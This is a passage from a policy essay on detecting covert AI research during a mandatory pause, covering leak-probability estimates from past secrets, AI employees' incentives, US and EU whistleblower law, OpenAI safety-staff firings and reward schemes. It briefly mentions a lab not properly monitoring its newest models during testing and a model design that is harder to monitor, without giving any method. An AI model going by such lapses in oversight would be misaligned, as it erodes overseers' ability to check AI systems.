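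Shared blame has a less predictable effect. An engineer who has spent a year on a banned project can't report it without admitting to a crime, and has more to admit the longer they stay. Yet Dyck and colleagues found that for many employees the more important benefit of exposing a fraud was avoiding legal trouble over their own part in it. If people on a covert project suspect a colleague is about to talk, they may hurry to talk first.

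### How three secrets came out

Theranos, a Californian company, promised to run a wide range of medical tests on a few drops of blood. Inspectors visited its laboratory in December 2013 and found some violations. But they seem to have missed the section containing the company's own blood-testing machines, called Edisons. Newspaper reporting said that employees there had orders not to go in or out during an inspection, and that the inspectors saw only a section with conventional equipment. The Verge (2015) found this reporting consistent with the official inspection documents. Theranos later pointed out that the regulator had made no finding on the allegation that the company hid the laboratory.

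Erika Cheung had worked in the Theranos laboratory and quit in April 2014. About 17 months later, she sent a complaint to the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal regulator, and inspectors went back that autumn. They may have been due to return anyway, since CMS described the visit as a "recertification and complaint survey", but this time they had an insider's account of what was wrong. In January 2016 CMS told Theranos that its practices posed "immediate jeopardy to patient safety", as Fortune (2016) reported. Neither inspection nor whistleblowing worked well alone here, because the first inspectors didn't know what to look for and Cheung couldn't inspect the laboratory after she left.

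Volkswagen insiders knew for years that the company was cheating on emissions tests, but it was outsiders who discovered it. Starting in 2006, the company's engineers developed software that detected when a diesel car was undergoing an official emissions test and turned up its pollution controls. On the road, the cars emitted far more than the law allowed. When Volkswagen pleaded guilty in the United States in 2017, it admitted that some engineers had objected early on and that a manager had told them to continue and not get caught.

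Researchers at West Virginia University discovered the discrepancy in 2013 by driving the cars with portable measuring equipment. One model emitted up to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen blamed technical faults for more than a year. There is no public record of any employee telling a regulator the truth before August 2015, when one ignored his superiors' instructions and told California officials. By then the state had strong evidence and was refusing to approve the company's new diesels.

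If just 50 people understood the software for those nine years, and each had a 1% chance of exposing it in any year, the chance that none of them would do so was about 1%. The true annual chance per person at Volkswagen was therefore probably much lower. AI inspectors also couldn't count on outside testing to make up for insiders' silence, because a covert AI project could keep its models private, whereas Volkswagen had to put its cars on public roads.

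Mordechai Vanunu was a technician at Israel's nuclear research centre near Dimona. American scientists had visited the centre repeatedly in the 1960s without finding the underground plant where Israel separated plutonium for bombs. Vanunu secretly photographed the plant, lost his job in 1985 and took the pictures to the *Sunday Times* in London, which published the story in October 1986. By then, Israeli agents had lured him to Rome and kidnapped him. An Israeli court sentenced him to 18 years in prison, and he spent more than 11 of them in solitary confinement.

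The newspaper reported that only about 150 of Dimona's 2,700 workers could enter the underground plant. If that number held for 20 years, there was one public disclosure in 3,000 person-years, which gives a p of about 0.03%. That is low, but about 80 times Grimes's figure for PRISM. It may be too high because, like Grimes's figure, it comes from a secret that was exposed. The disclosure didn't stop Israel's programme, which the government still neither confirms nor denies.

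Cheung and Vanunu both spoke out after leaving. A covert project's leaders would therefore have to worry about former staff as well, and N would grow whenever they replaced someone. Both gave outsiders something they could check. Cheung could describe particular tests and machines, and Vanunu had photographs that nuclear scientists could examine. Someone leaving a covert AI project would be much more convincing with a few pages of code and experiment records than with only a verbal account of the team's work.

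### Would AI employees talk?

We can't measure p directly for AI researchers, because there has never been a pause for them to break. But they criticise their own industry unusually often. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of leading AI companies published a letter calling for "a right to warn" the public about the dangers of advanced AI. Eleven of them were current or former OpenAI employees. The four who still worked there all signed anonymously, which suggests that they expected to be punished if they gave their names.

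The July 2026 statement by more than 1,200 AI employees shows that worry about the pace of AI is now common inside the companies. It is weaker evidence that employees would report a covert project. The signers at Anthropic were publicly agreeing with their chief executive, and reporting him to the authorities would be much harder. Some signers might also think a particular ban was foolish, since the statement did not call for a pause.

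Money would probably make most insiders less willing to talk. Many AI employees own shares in their companies, and exposing a crime could wipe out much of the value. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and signed that year's letter, said he had been prepared to give up shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth rather than promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI later let him keep them. Some people will take that risk, as he did, but most wouldn't. The effect should weaken once employees can sell their shares, and someone who has already made a fortune can afford to lose a job.

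Belief in the company's mission could make researchers either more or less likely to report a secret project. Some joined because they thought AI might be catastrophic and wanted careful people to build it. If their company broke a pause, some of them would be horrified and report it. Others might decide that a less careful rival was surely cheating too, and that their own company had better build it first. A leader recruiting for a covert project would look for the second group, so an estimate of p based on a survey of the whole company could be much too high.

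National loyalty would be the strongest reason for silence in a government project. Many people would think it wrong to help a rival country, even if they disliked the project. An American who told Chinese inspectors about a secret American laboratory might also be prosecuted for espionage, and a Chinese researcher who told American inspectors could expect at least as harsh a punishment. Vanunu's treatment was a warning to anyone in his position. The defectors who described Soviet and Iraqi weapons work show that some insiders will still inform, but they had to leave their countries to speak safely.

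For a covert AI project, a p between 0.03% and 1% a year seems defensible. The low end is about the rate at Dimona, where the work was a state secret. The high end is a guess for a private company whose staff mostly support the pause. This range is too wide to predict whether a particular project would be exposed, but it shows how much a project's size would matter.

### Can a large project stay hidden?

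MIRI, the institute behind the draft agreement for a long pause, argues that a large covert project would be hard to hide because it needs both chips and people. Authorities could trace chips through their few manufacturers, look for data centres using satellite images and electricity records, and hear from whistleblowers. They could also keep track of the best researchers. MIRI guesses that if the top 500 stopped working on frontier AI, progress in algorithms would fall to about a third of its current rate. Checking that 500 particular people aren't doing banned research doesn't sound very difficult.

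MIRI concedes that some chips would escape, and guesses that they would be equivalent to between 10,000 and 500,000 H100s. With even 10,000 H100s, a covert project could reach the draft agreement's limit for a training run in less than two days. MIRI also assumed that people would still drive AI research, and it admits that verification would be harder if AI systems took it over.

Harack, Trager and colleagues are more doubtful about what outsiders could see. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, they accept that a government can learn roughly what another country is investing in computing and power, but conclude that it can't reliably find out in detail what that country's computers are doing unless the country cooperates. A satellite might reveal a new data centre without showing whether it was serving customers or training a forbidden model.

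One reader of MIRI's argument asked what would stop a Latin American drug cartel from buying chips and hiring researchers. MIRI replied that governments would crack down on chip smuggling, that few people have the necessary knowledge, and that social pressure would keep most of them from joining. This is fairly convincing for a cartel, which would struggle to recruit a strong research team quietly, but less so for a government, which could appeal to its researchers' patriotism and protect the site.

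The leak formula supports MIRI's view on large projects. If 500 people know about a project for two years, the chance that at least one of them exposes it is about 26% if p is 0.03%, and almost 100% if p is 1%. For 20 people over the same period, the chance is only between 1% and 33%. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists keeping the organisation small as an obvious way to defeat whistleblowing. Researchers have developed many useful algorithms with only a few chips, so a team of 20 could do real damage.

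Wasil and colleagues also warn that a determined cheat could physically stop employees from contacting the authorities or block their messages. Like Scher, they suggest interviewing staff, and they specify that the interviews should be regular and in person. An employee who would never secretly approach an official might still hesitate to lie to one. Inspectors could begin with the few hundred most important researchers. Vague answers from several who had recently changed jobs would give the authorities a lead even if nobody had revealed the hidden work.

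## What protects an AI employee who reports a breach?

Most American whistleblower laws protect employees who report illegal conduct, but not those who report dangerous conduct that is legal. A mandatory research pause would make some research illegal, so it would give AI employees more protection even if it never mentioned them. A voluntary pause would give them much less.

Suppose an engineer at an AI company in San Francisco maintains the software that feeds data to training runs. She notices that a project to improve the company's training methods is still running under another name, though it should have ended when a pause began. Her legal position depends on who ordered the pause, what her job is and whom she tells.

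### If the pause is law

In California, an employee who reports a breach would rely mainly on section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code. It protects her if she has reasonable cause to believe that her employer is violating a state or federal statute, rule or regulation, even if she turns out to be wrong. She may tell a government agency, her supervisor, or a colleague with authority to investigate, and the company can't forbid her to go to the government.

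The employee's report would easily fit section 1102.5 if, for example, the FRONTIER Act had passed and the Secretary of Commerce had suspended the project, because continuing it would then violate a federal statute. An international agreement alone might not be enough, because the section covers statutes, rules and regulations but does not mention treaties. A government that joins a pause should therefore also write the ban into domestic law.

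New York's general whistleblower law, section 740 of its Labor Law, goes further than California's section 1102.5. It also protects someone who reasonably believes that her employer's conduct poses a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, even if the conduct is legal. It covers former employees and individual contractors, while contractors generally have no claim under the California law. New York normally expects a whistleblower to try telling her employer before she goes to the authorities, but she can skip that step if she reasonably believes the company would destroy evidence, which is a realistic fear with a covert project.

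*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes New York as the exception among the states for its rule about public danger, but Illinois has had a similar rule since 2025. California, where most of the leading American AI companies are based, has no such rule.

### If the pause is only a promise

OpenAI's September pause on training its most capable models is voluntary. If the engineer worked there and found that the training had continued, the company would have broken its word but not necessarily the law. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has the same weakness. President Trump called its commitments "morally binding" (Koch, 2026, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*), but section 1102.5 doesn't cover moral obligations.

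An OpenAI employee might still have a case if the company had lied. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Federal law also bans deceptive business practices. If OpenAI told the public that training had stopped when it hadn't, she could report the false statement instead of the training.

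An employee who reports a breach has a much weaker basis for risking her job under a voluntary pause than under a mandatory one. Under a mandatory pause, she would need good reason to believe that the forbidden project was running. Under a voluntary one, she would also need good reason to believe that the company's statements were illegal, and its lawyers could argue that it had only described its plans or had changed its mind.

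### SB 53 and the laws modelled on it

SB 53's own whistleblower rules, in force since January 2026, cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The engineer in the example looks after data software, so she probably wouldn't qualify, though a safety researcher would. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened the bill's safeguards. Earlier versions had covered contractors and unpaid advisers.

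Even the safety researcher could report under SB 53 only if she had reasonable cause to believe that the company had violated SB 53 or was creating a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk. Like the FRONTIER Act, SB 53 sets the threshold for such a risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. An experiment on a small model would rarely meet that threshold, even if it led to a much better training method.

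These limits don't take away anyone's rights under section 1102.5, so SB 53 adds the most protection for safety staff who see a serious danger that isn't illegal. The law also requires the largest developers to let those staff report anonymously inside the company and to give them monthly updates on the company's response. Like telling a supervisor, an internal report would be of little use if the chief executive had approved the project.

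OpenAI opposed SB 53, but in August, after the Hugging Face attack, it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Extending the whistleblower rules to every employee and contractor would be a simple way to do that.

The law has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026). New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and has no whistleblower section, so staff there would rely on section 740. An engineer in Illinois would probably also be better protected by the state's general whistleblower law than by its frontier law, SB 315, because breaking a research pause wouldn't necessarily break SB 315.

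### Europe protects more people, but less research

The European Union's whistleblower directive covers employees, contractors, shareholders, job applicants and former staff. They need reasonable grounds to believe their report is true. They can go straight to the authorities, and can usually go to the press if the authorities fail to act within three months. If the company fires someone who made a report, it has to prove that it had another reason.

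Since August 2026, these protections have applied to reports about breaches of the EU's AI Act. But the Act exempts research and development done before a company puts a model on the market or into service. A covert project might never get that far, so an employee who exposed it might not be reporting a breach of the Act. Some countries' own laws fill part of this gap. France, for example, protects people who report a threat to the public interest. To protect such employees reliably across Europe, the EU would have to put the pause into a law that the directive covers.

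### What Congress has proposed

The United States has no general federal law protecting private-sector whistleblowers, only separate laws for particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud. Sayidali and colleagues, who want stronger protection, conclude that it is unclear whether the law would have protected a hypothetical OpenAI employee who foresaw the Hugging Face attack and warned the government.

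Something close to their example happened at OpenAI. Months before the attack, two employees told executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing, according to a letter from 20 House Democrats described by Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*. The letter, which cites the *New York Times*, says the executives replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. Such poor monitoring may be dangerous without being illegal.

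Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect AI employees who report illegal conduct or a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security. Sayidali and colleagues point out that a similar standard has covered federal employees for decades, and that courts haven't required a looming catastrophe for a report to be protected.

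In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered a nearly identical version of Grassley's bill as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Their amendment also covers contractors. It does not appear to have become law by early December, and the original bill will lapse in January unless Congress passes it.

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft by U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would protect current and former employees and contractors who report a breach of federal law on developing, deploying or operating AI (an "AI violation"). They could report to regulators, law enforcement, members of Congress, a supervisor, or anyone working for the employer whom they reasonably believe can investigate.

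The draft also refers to the law for federal employees, which protects reports of danger. That reference might extend the same protection to employees of private AI companies, but the wording is too unclear for an engineer to risk her career on it. Under a mandatory pause, she wouldn't need to rely on it, because she would be reporting a violation of federal law.

The FRONTIER Act, which Trahan also sponsors, would create the orders that make continued work illegal. But the official summary from Trahan's office lists no whistleblower section, so the engineer would have to rely on state law. The bill would override state rules on AI transparency, audits and incident reporting but preserve general laws such as section 1102.5. Congress could fix the omission by copying the whistleblower section from the earlier draft.

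| Law or proposal | Status in December 2026 | Who is covered | What the report must concern | Does it cover a breach of a mandatory pause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, section 1102.5 | In force | Employees | Illegal conduct | Yes, if the pause is in a statute or regulation |
| New York, section 740 | In force | Current and former employees, individual contractors | Illegal conduct, or a substantial and specific public danger | Yes |
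| California's SB 53 | In force | Employees responsible for critical safety risks | Breaches of SB 53, or a danger from catastrophic risk | Only if it also meets one of those tests |
| EU directive with the AI Act | In force | Employees, contractors, applicants and others | Breaches of the EU laws it covers | Only if the pause is in such a law |
| Grassley's bill and amendment | Proposed | AI employees, and contractors under the amendment | Illegal conduct, or a substantial and specific danger | Yes |
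| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft | Current and former employees and contractors | Breaches of federal AI law, and perhaps public dangers | Yes, if the pause is federal law |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposed | No whistleblower section in the official summary | Not applicable | Would make the work illegal, but leave protection to other laws |

### What she would get if the company fired her

Under section 1102.5, the engineer would have to show that her report contributed to the company's decision to fire her. The company would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway. If it fired her within 90 days of her report, she would generally start with a presumption in her favour. She could get her job back and recover lost pay, other damages and legal fees. A court could also make the company pay her a penalty of up to $10,000.

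The Great American AI Act would double a fired whistleblower's back pay. She would first complain to the Department of Labor. If the department hadn't decided within 180 days, she could take the company to a jury trial in federal court. Suppose she earns $300,000 a year and wins after 18 months without work. Her back pay would be $450,000, so she would get $900,000 plus interest. But if the firing also cost her $3 million in unvested shares, doubling her back pay wouldn't make up for that loss. She would have to persuade the court to include the shares in her other damages.

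Retaliatory firing is hard to prove because companies rarely admit to it. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee and that her objections played no part in the firing. She denies discriminating against anyone. Outsiders can't tell from the timing alone who is right, and an employee deciding whether to report a covert project would be just as unsure how a court would see her own case.

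### Contracts that keep staff quiet

In May 2024, the press reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. The agreement also barred employees from revealing that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo risked shares worth nearly $2 million by refusing to sign, according to Sayidali and colleagues. After the press coverage, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's vested shares, removed the promise from its standard exit papers and released most former staff from it.

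That July, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements had also discouraged staff from going to federal regulators. OpenAI replied that its policies protected their right to do so. An unenforceable agreement can still keep employees quiet, because most won't pay a lawyer to find out whether it is valid.

OpenAI's changes removed the most obvious threat, but a company can still influence its staff through money, since employees of a private company may need its permission to sell their shares. Many American employers also require staff to take disputes to private arbitration, where the public may never learn what happened. The Great American AI Act would let whistleblowers go to court even if they had agreed to arbitration, and would stop companies from using contracts to take away whistleblowers' other rights under the act.

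Trade-secret law is a more immediate problem for the engineer, because her best evidence would be code and experiment records. A 2016 federal law lets her give trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer if she does so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This is another reason a mandatory pause would help her more than a voluntary one, since a company that broke a voluntary pledge might not be breaking the law.

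The 2016 law protects disclosing information more clearly than copying documents. Soon after it passed, the insurer Unum sued an employee, Timothy Loftus, who had taken company documents and given them to his lawyer. Loftus said he was exposing wrongdoing, but the judge let the case continue because he hadn't yet shown that he met the law's conditions. Section 1102.5 also has an exception to its protection for employees who breach trade secret confidentiality. The engineer would be safer noting the project's name, the dates and where the records are, and letting investigators collect the files. But if she thinks the company will delete them, she has to weigh the legal risk of copying them against the risk of losing the proof.

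### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, Mikita Balesni had also worked on OpenAI's own inquiry, and Jasmine Wang had helped lead its work on arguing that models are safe. The *Wall Street Journal* reported on 1 October that OpenAI had accused them of sharing confidential information with an unnamed outside AI safety organisation (cited in Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*).

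Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied on 8 October in an open letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They said they didn't believe they had dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Korbak had tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still writing during the investigation. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI reasoning readable, with the knowledge of executives and board members, and had removed sensitive details before sharing material. They also denied leaking a story to *The Information* about a model design that is harder to monitor.

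Each researcher gave a different reason for being fired. Korbak said OpenAI told him in person, but not in writing, that it was because of how he had communicated with METR (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). According to Koch, Balesni said the company told him it no longer trusted him because he was talking too much to outside safety organisations. Wang said she was fired for opening an executive's email. She had been given access for recruiting, had asked IT to remove it, and says she reported the mistake within minutes.

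OpenAI responded the next day that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*). It called the violations a "significant breach of trust" and denied firing the researchers for raising safety concerns (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct*, 2026). The company told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not link the firings to METR.

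By late October, the press had reported that OpenAI checked the researchers' personal phones and found they had used disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, who was then at Redwood Research and was one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. Constantin reports that the researchers deny ever giving OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company. In their letter of 29 October, the House Democrats asked Altman what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified firing them.

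The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. Disappearing messages might break a company's rules even if nobody shared a secret, and they make it harder for either side to prove what was in them. But OpenAI has shown the public little to support its accusation. If the rules were clear, it could publish them without revealing anything confidential about the three researchers.

A similar dispute had followed OpenAI's firing of Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024. The official reason was mainly that he had shared a document with outside researchers. According to *OpenAI #8: The Right to Warn*, he said the company told him that he was being fired rather than warned because of a security memo he had sent to members of its board.

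The 2026 firings may discourage other employees from speaking up even if OpenAI had good reasons for them. Korbak and colleagues wrote that staff no longer knew what was allowed, and asked the company to explain how employees may work with outside safety organisations. During a pause, the engineer in San Francisco would probably remember that OpenAI fired a man whose job included talking to outside investigators.

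### Is an evaluator someone she may tell?

Reporting a breach to an embedded evaluator is probably not a protected disclosure under California law. Section 1102.5 protects reports to the government, to a supervisor, or to another employee who can investigate, and a METR researcher is none of these. SB 53's list of people whom safety staff may tell doesn't include outside evaluators either. If an engineer correctly told an evaluator that a banned project was still running, the company might therefore still be free to fire her for breaking its confidentiality rules.

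The Great American AI Act might protect an employee who talks to an evaluator if the evaluator counted as someone "working for the employer" with authority to investigate. A court might accept that Accenture, which Anthropic pays, fits that description, but it could less easily accept this of an organisation that takes no money from the company. An employee could then have less protection for talking to the more independent evaluator, which the draft's sponsors surely don't want. The same problem could arise with the FRONTIER Act's independent verification organisations, since they would be private bodies.

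A resident inspector who works for the government would largely avoid this problem, because telling the inspector would be telling a government agency. That is a good reason to use officials as inspectors during a pause, or at least to give private inspectors the same legal status. Congress could give them that status by adding licensed evaluators to the list of people whom employees may tell. It should also override any agreement, such as OpenAI's current terms, that requires evaluators to inform the company when someone approaches them.

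Until then, the engineer would be safer reporting to a regulator first and asking the regulator to contact the evaluator. In Europe, a company could solve the problem itself by appointing its evaluator to run its internal reporting channel, since the whistleblower directive lets an outside body do this. Telling the evaluator would then count as an internal report.

### China and classified projects

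Chinese policy encourages some insiders to report wrongdoing to their own government. In 2019 the State Council, China's cabinet, called for a system to protect people who expose serious violations inside companies. But officials don't always welcome warnings. In January 2020 police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues about a new illness that turned out to be COVID-19. The authorities withdrew the reprimand after he died of the disease.

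If China passed a law to enforce a pause, an engineer in Beijing might be fairly safe reporting a private company that had defied the government. She would be in much more danger if the government itself were running the project. China's state secrets and espionage laws are broad, and the authorities could treat a conversation with a foreign inspector as a serious crime.

American staff on classified projects have some protection if they use approved channels. Someone working for an intelligence agency can report to its inspector general and, by following set procedures, to the congressional intelligence committees. The law also forbids agencies to retaliate by revoking the person's security clearance. But these whistleblowers mostly can't sue, so they depend on officials within the same government to enforce their rights. If they told a journalist or a Chinese inspector, they could go to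 prison.

Staff on a secret government project might also struggle to show that it was illegal. A president who wanted a secret AI programme could obtain a classified legal opinion approving it, and the staff might never see the reasoning. The Great American AI Act's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activities, and the EU's whistleblower directive leaves national rules on classified information in place. Both exceptions are understandable, but they leave the least protection for people who discover that their own government is breaking a pause.

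## How should reports be rewarded, received and investigated?

Protecting employees from dismissal makes it less risky to report a covert project, but they still take some risk and get nothing for it. The US government pays for some kinds of tips, and it could also pay for reports of secret research during a pause. A report would also have to reach someone who could understand it and secure the evidence before the company deleted it.

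### How the SEC pays for tips

Scher offers the reward programme of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) as a model for a research pause. The programme runs under the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 law on financial regulation. Anyone who voluntarily gives the SEC original information can claim 10% to 30% of the money collected if the information leads to a successful case with more than $1 million in penalties. Scher says the programme has paid over $2 billion so far.

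In the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, the SEC made 65 awards worth more than $158 million (Smoak, 2026, *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*). The year before, 48 people received just over $60 million. A few people get most of the money. In April, one whistleblower won more than $50 million for a tip about a company that had misled investors (Bloomberg Law, 2026, *SEC Awards Whistleblower Over $50 Million for Enforcement Tip*). Three people had received nearly 90% of the $88 million awarded by August (Wang, 2026, *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size*).

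Most tips to the SEC earn no award. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts about 27,000 tips that year, about 12,000 of them from two people. The SEC pays more for important information and for help during the investigation, and less to people who waited too long to report or took part in the wrongdoing. In fiscal 2025, it reduced eight awards for delay and four because the whistleblower had joined in the misconduct or profited from it.

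### Does money bring better reports?

The best evidence on rewards comes from an older law, the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue a company for defrauding the government and keep 15% to 30% of what the government recovers. *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) studied more than 5,000 of these lawsuits from 1994 to 2012. Three appeals-court rulings had made suing more lucrative, but only in the regions those courts covered, so the study could compare those regions with the rest of the country.

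After the rulings, courts in the affected regions received 6.9% more whistleblower lawsuits. The Justice Department spent 36.5% longer investigating the average case, and the share of cases it joined and the share that settled each rose by about 3%. This suggests that the money did not mainly attract groundless claims, since officials would presumably have dismissed more of those quickly. Whistleblowers were no less likely than before to raise the problem inside the company first.

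The same economists' earlier paper, *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (2019), gave more reason for concern about false reports, because only 30% of the lawsuits ended in a settlement. Some of the other claims may have been true but hard to prove. *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud* concludes that fraudulent reports have not been a major problem in several US programmes. In its theoretical model, governments need larger rewards, tougher penalties for lying and courts that seldom make mistakes where retaliation is severe. AI employees could face severe retaliation, so a pause would probably need both the larger rewards and the tougher penalties.

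Rewards may also prevent some wrongdoing. A study by Lee, an accounting researcher, found that state reward laws made accounting fraud about 7% less likely at the companies they covered, according to Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school. The SEC's programme had a similar effect. Laboratory experiments are less encouraging for a long pause in AI research. *A Fresh Look at Whistleblower Rewards* (Nyreröd and Spagnolo, 2021) reviews one in which rewards strongly deterred people from making a single illegal deal but had a limited effect when the same people dealt with each other repeatedly, as members of a covert project would.

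British financial regulators rejected rewards for whistleblowers in 2014. *The Inside Track* (Lockhart, 2024) lists their objections, which include cost, the quality of tips and the danger that people would entrap each other. An employee at an AI company could, for example, start a forbidden experiment under a colleague's account and then report it. Investigators would need login records good enough to expose this.

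Very large rewards might also lead managers to tell their staff less. McCombs School of Business' *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire* describes a theoretical model by Ronghuo Zheng and Lin Nan in which managers who fear whistleblowing hide problems from employees who could fix them. The leaders of a covert project would restrict information regardless of the reward, so the greater harm would be at honest companies, where managers might stop discussing borderline projects openly.

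### What a breach might pay

The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of the FRONTIER Act lists no rewards for whistleblowers, but Congress could add a programme like the SEC's. The bill's fines of up to $10 million a day could reach $300 million for a single violation lasting 30 days, and a whistleblower who received 10% to 30% of that would get $30 million to $90 million. The SEC's $50 million award in April falls within this range.

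An engineer who expects to lose $3 million in unvested shares would come out ahead, on average, if she had more than a 10% chance of receiving the minimum $30 million. But the $10 million a day is a maximum. If the company paid $1 million a day, the minimum award would be $3 million, and she would break even only if she were certain to get it. A senior researcher with $40 million in shares might lose half of that when the news came out, and would need a 67% chance of receiving $30 million to break even on average. Rewards would therefore tempt junior staff more than the senior people who know most about a project.

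Few whistleblowers can expect sums this large. Dey and colleagues estimate that whistleblowers under the False Claims Act have an expected reward of about $140,000 and a lasting fall in income of about $6,500 a year. The reward would cover that loss for about 21 years, but it would replace only a small fraction of $3 million in shares. The income estimate is crude because it is based partly on the neighbourhoods where whistleblowers lived.

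Paying whistleblowers a percentage of a daily fine also rewards them for waiting. If the fine were $10 million a day, each extra day of silence would add between $1 million and $3 million to the award. The SEC discourages delay by cutting awards, but a simpler rule during a pause would be to pay a fixed sum for the first useful report and reduce it for each week the person knew and said nothing.

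The people with the best evidence of a forbidden project would often have worked on it themselves. The SEC refuses awards to anyone convicted of a related crime, while the US tax agency excludes only people convicted of planning and starting the scheme. The tax agency paid $104 million to Bradley Birkenfeld, a banker who had served two and a half years in prison for helping clients of the Swiss bank UBS evade tax. Its rule would suit a pause better, preferably combined with immunity from prosecution for the first member of a covert project to report it.

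### Paying when nobody pays a fine

The SEC pays whistleblowers from a fund made up of penalties on people who broke the law, so taxpayers don't bear the cost. The fund held about $319 million in September 2025, but each award is a share of what the SEC collects in that case. In one 2025 case, a whistleblower identified important witnesses and documents and saved investigators a lot of time, but got no payment because the SEC had collected nothing when it decided the award.

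This would happen often during a pause. A group of academics might have no money, a foreign government would not pay an American fine, and officials might stop a project before it had done enough to justify a large penalty. Awards could also shrink if officials lost interest in enforcement. In fiscal 2026, the SEC's financial penalties and recoveries fell to about $1.1 billion across 348 cases, according to WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026).

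Fixed awards would solve this problem if someone had already set the money aside. A fund of $100 million could pay $5 million each for 20 confirmed reports. The money could come from a levy on AI companies' computing or from the countries in an international pause. Relying on Congress to vote the money each year would be riskier. When Congress created rewards for reporting money laundering in 2021, it made them depend on annual funding and provided none in the bill, as Nyreröd and Spagnolo point out. In 2022, Congress replaced that arrangement with a fund supplied by fines.

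Governments can also encourage reports without paying for them. In 1973 the director of the CIA, James Schlesinger, ordered all employees to tell him about any activities outside the agency's legal charter. Scher suggests national leaders could do something similar during a pause by declaring that secret AI research is a serious offence even when a superior has ordered it.

### Who should receive the report?

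Someone outside the company has to receive the report, but a national regulator may not be independent enough. Journalists and investors accused the German payments company Wirecard of false accounting in 2008, 2015 and 2016. The German financial regulator investigated the accusers for market manipulation. In 2020 Wirecard admitted it could not find $2 billion. A government might be just as protective of its leading AI company, so employees should have a second place to report, such as an international body or a regulator in another country.

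The people reading the reports need to understand AI research. An employee might write that a job labeled "data quality" is updating weights on 512 chips. A clerk who didn't know that this meant the job was training a model could mistake the report for a minor workplace complaint. The office would need a few people who had trained models themselves.

The SEC accepts anonymous tips through a lawyer, and the whistleblower must give the agency her name only when she collects an award. This protects her from a careless official or a leak, and her lawyer can still pass on follow-up questions. Anonymity protects her less when few people know the secret. If only six people could have known about an experiment, asking the company about it would identify the source almost as clearly as naming her, so investigators should ask about several projects at once.

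Trade secrets are easier to handle if the first report only tells investigators where to find the records. If investigators later copy code, they should keep it on isolated computers and log everyone who opens it. Someone on a classified project should disclose even less at first, perhaps only the name of the agency and a request to speak to someone with the right clearance. The office receiving the report would need cleared staff and a secure room for these meetings.

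Most employees would need legal advice before sending anything, because a mistake can have serious consequences. Antoine Deltour, who exposed corporate tax deals in Luxembourg, received a suspended prison sentence in 2016, and the courts did not recognise him as a whistleblower until 2018. Lockhart found that reward programmes help whistleblowers get specialist lawyers, who often work for a share of any award. Without the prospect of an award, the government or a charity would have to pay for an hour or two with a lawyer who knew both employment and trade-secret law.

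### Article X of MIRI's draft treaty

MIRI's draft treaty includes rules for reports that cross borders. *Article X* protects "Covered Whistleblowers", meaning people who in good faith give credible information to a member country or to the treaty's international agency. They can report actual, attempted or planned violations, including hidden chips, undeclared data centres, forbidden research and false declarations. The article covers employees, contractors, suppliers and public officials, as well as family members and close associates who help or are in danger because of the report.

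Member countries would have to protect whistleblowers from dismissal, blacklisting, prosecution, imprisonment and other retaliation. Confidentiality agreements could not stop anyone from reporting. Each country would set up a reporting channel connected to the agency's own, where people could report anonymously. Revealing a whistleblower's identity without authorisation would violate the treaty. Countries would also have to offer whistleblowers and their families asylum or humanitarian protection, give them travel documents and arrange safe transit.

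Asylum for families could matter a great deal, because a government can punish an escaped researcher by targeting parents or children who stay behind. But a government running a covert project would be especially unlikely to let them leave. Another country would have to get the family out first, and a sudden family holiday might alert the security services.

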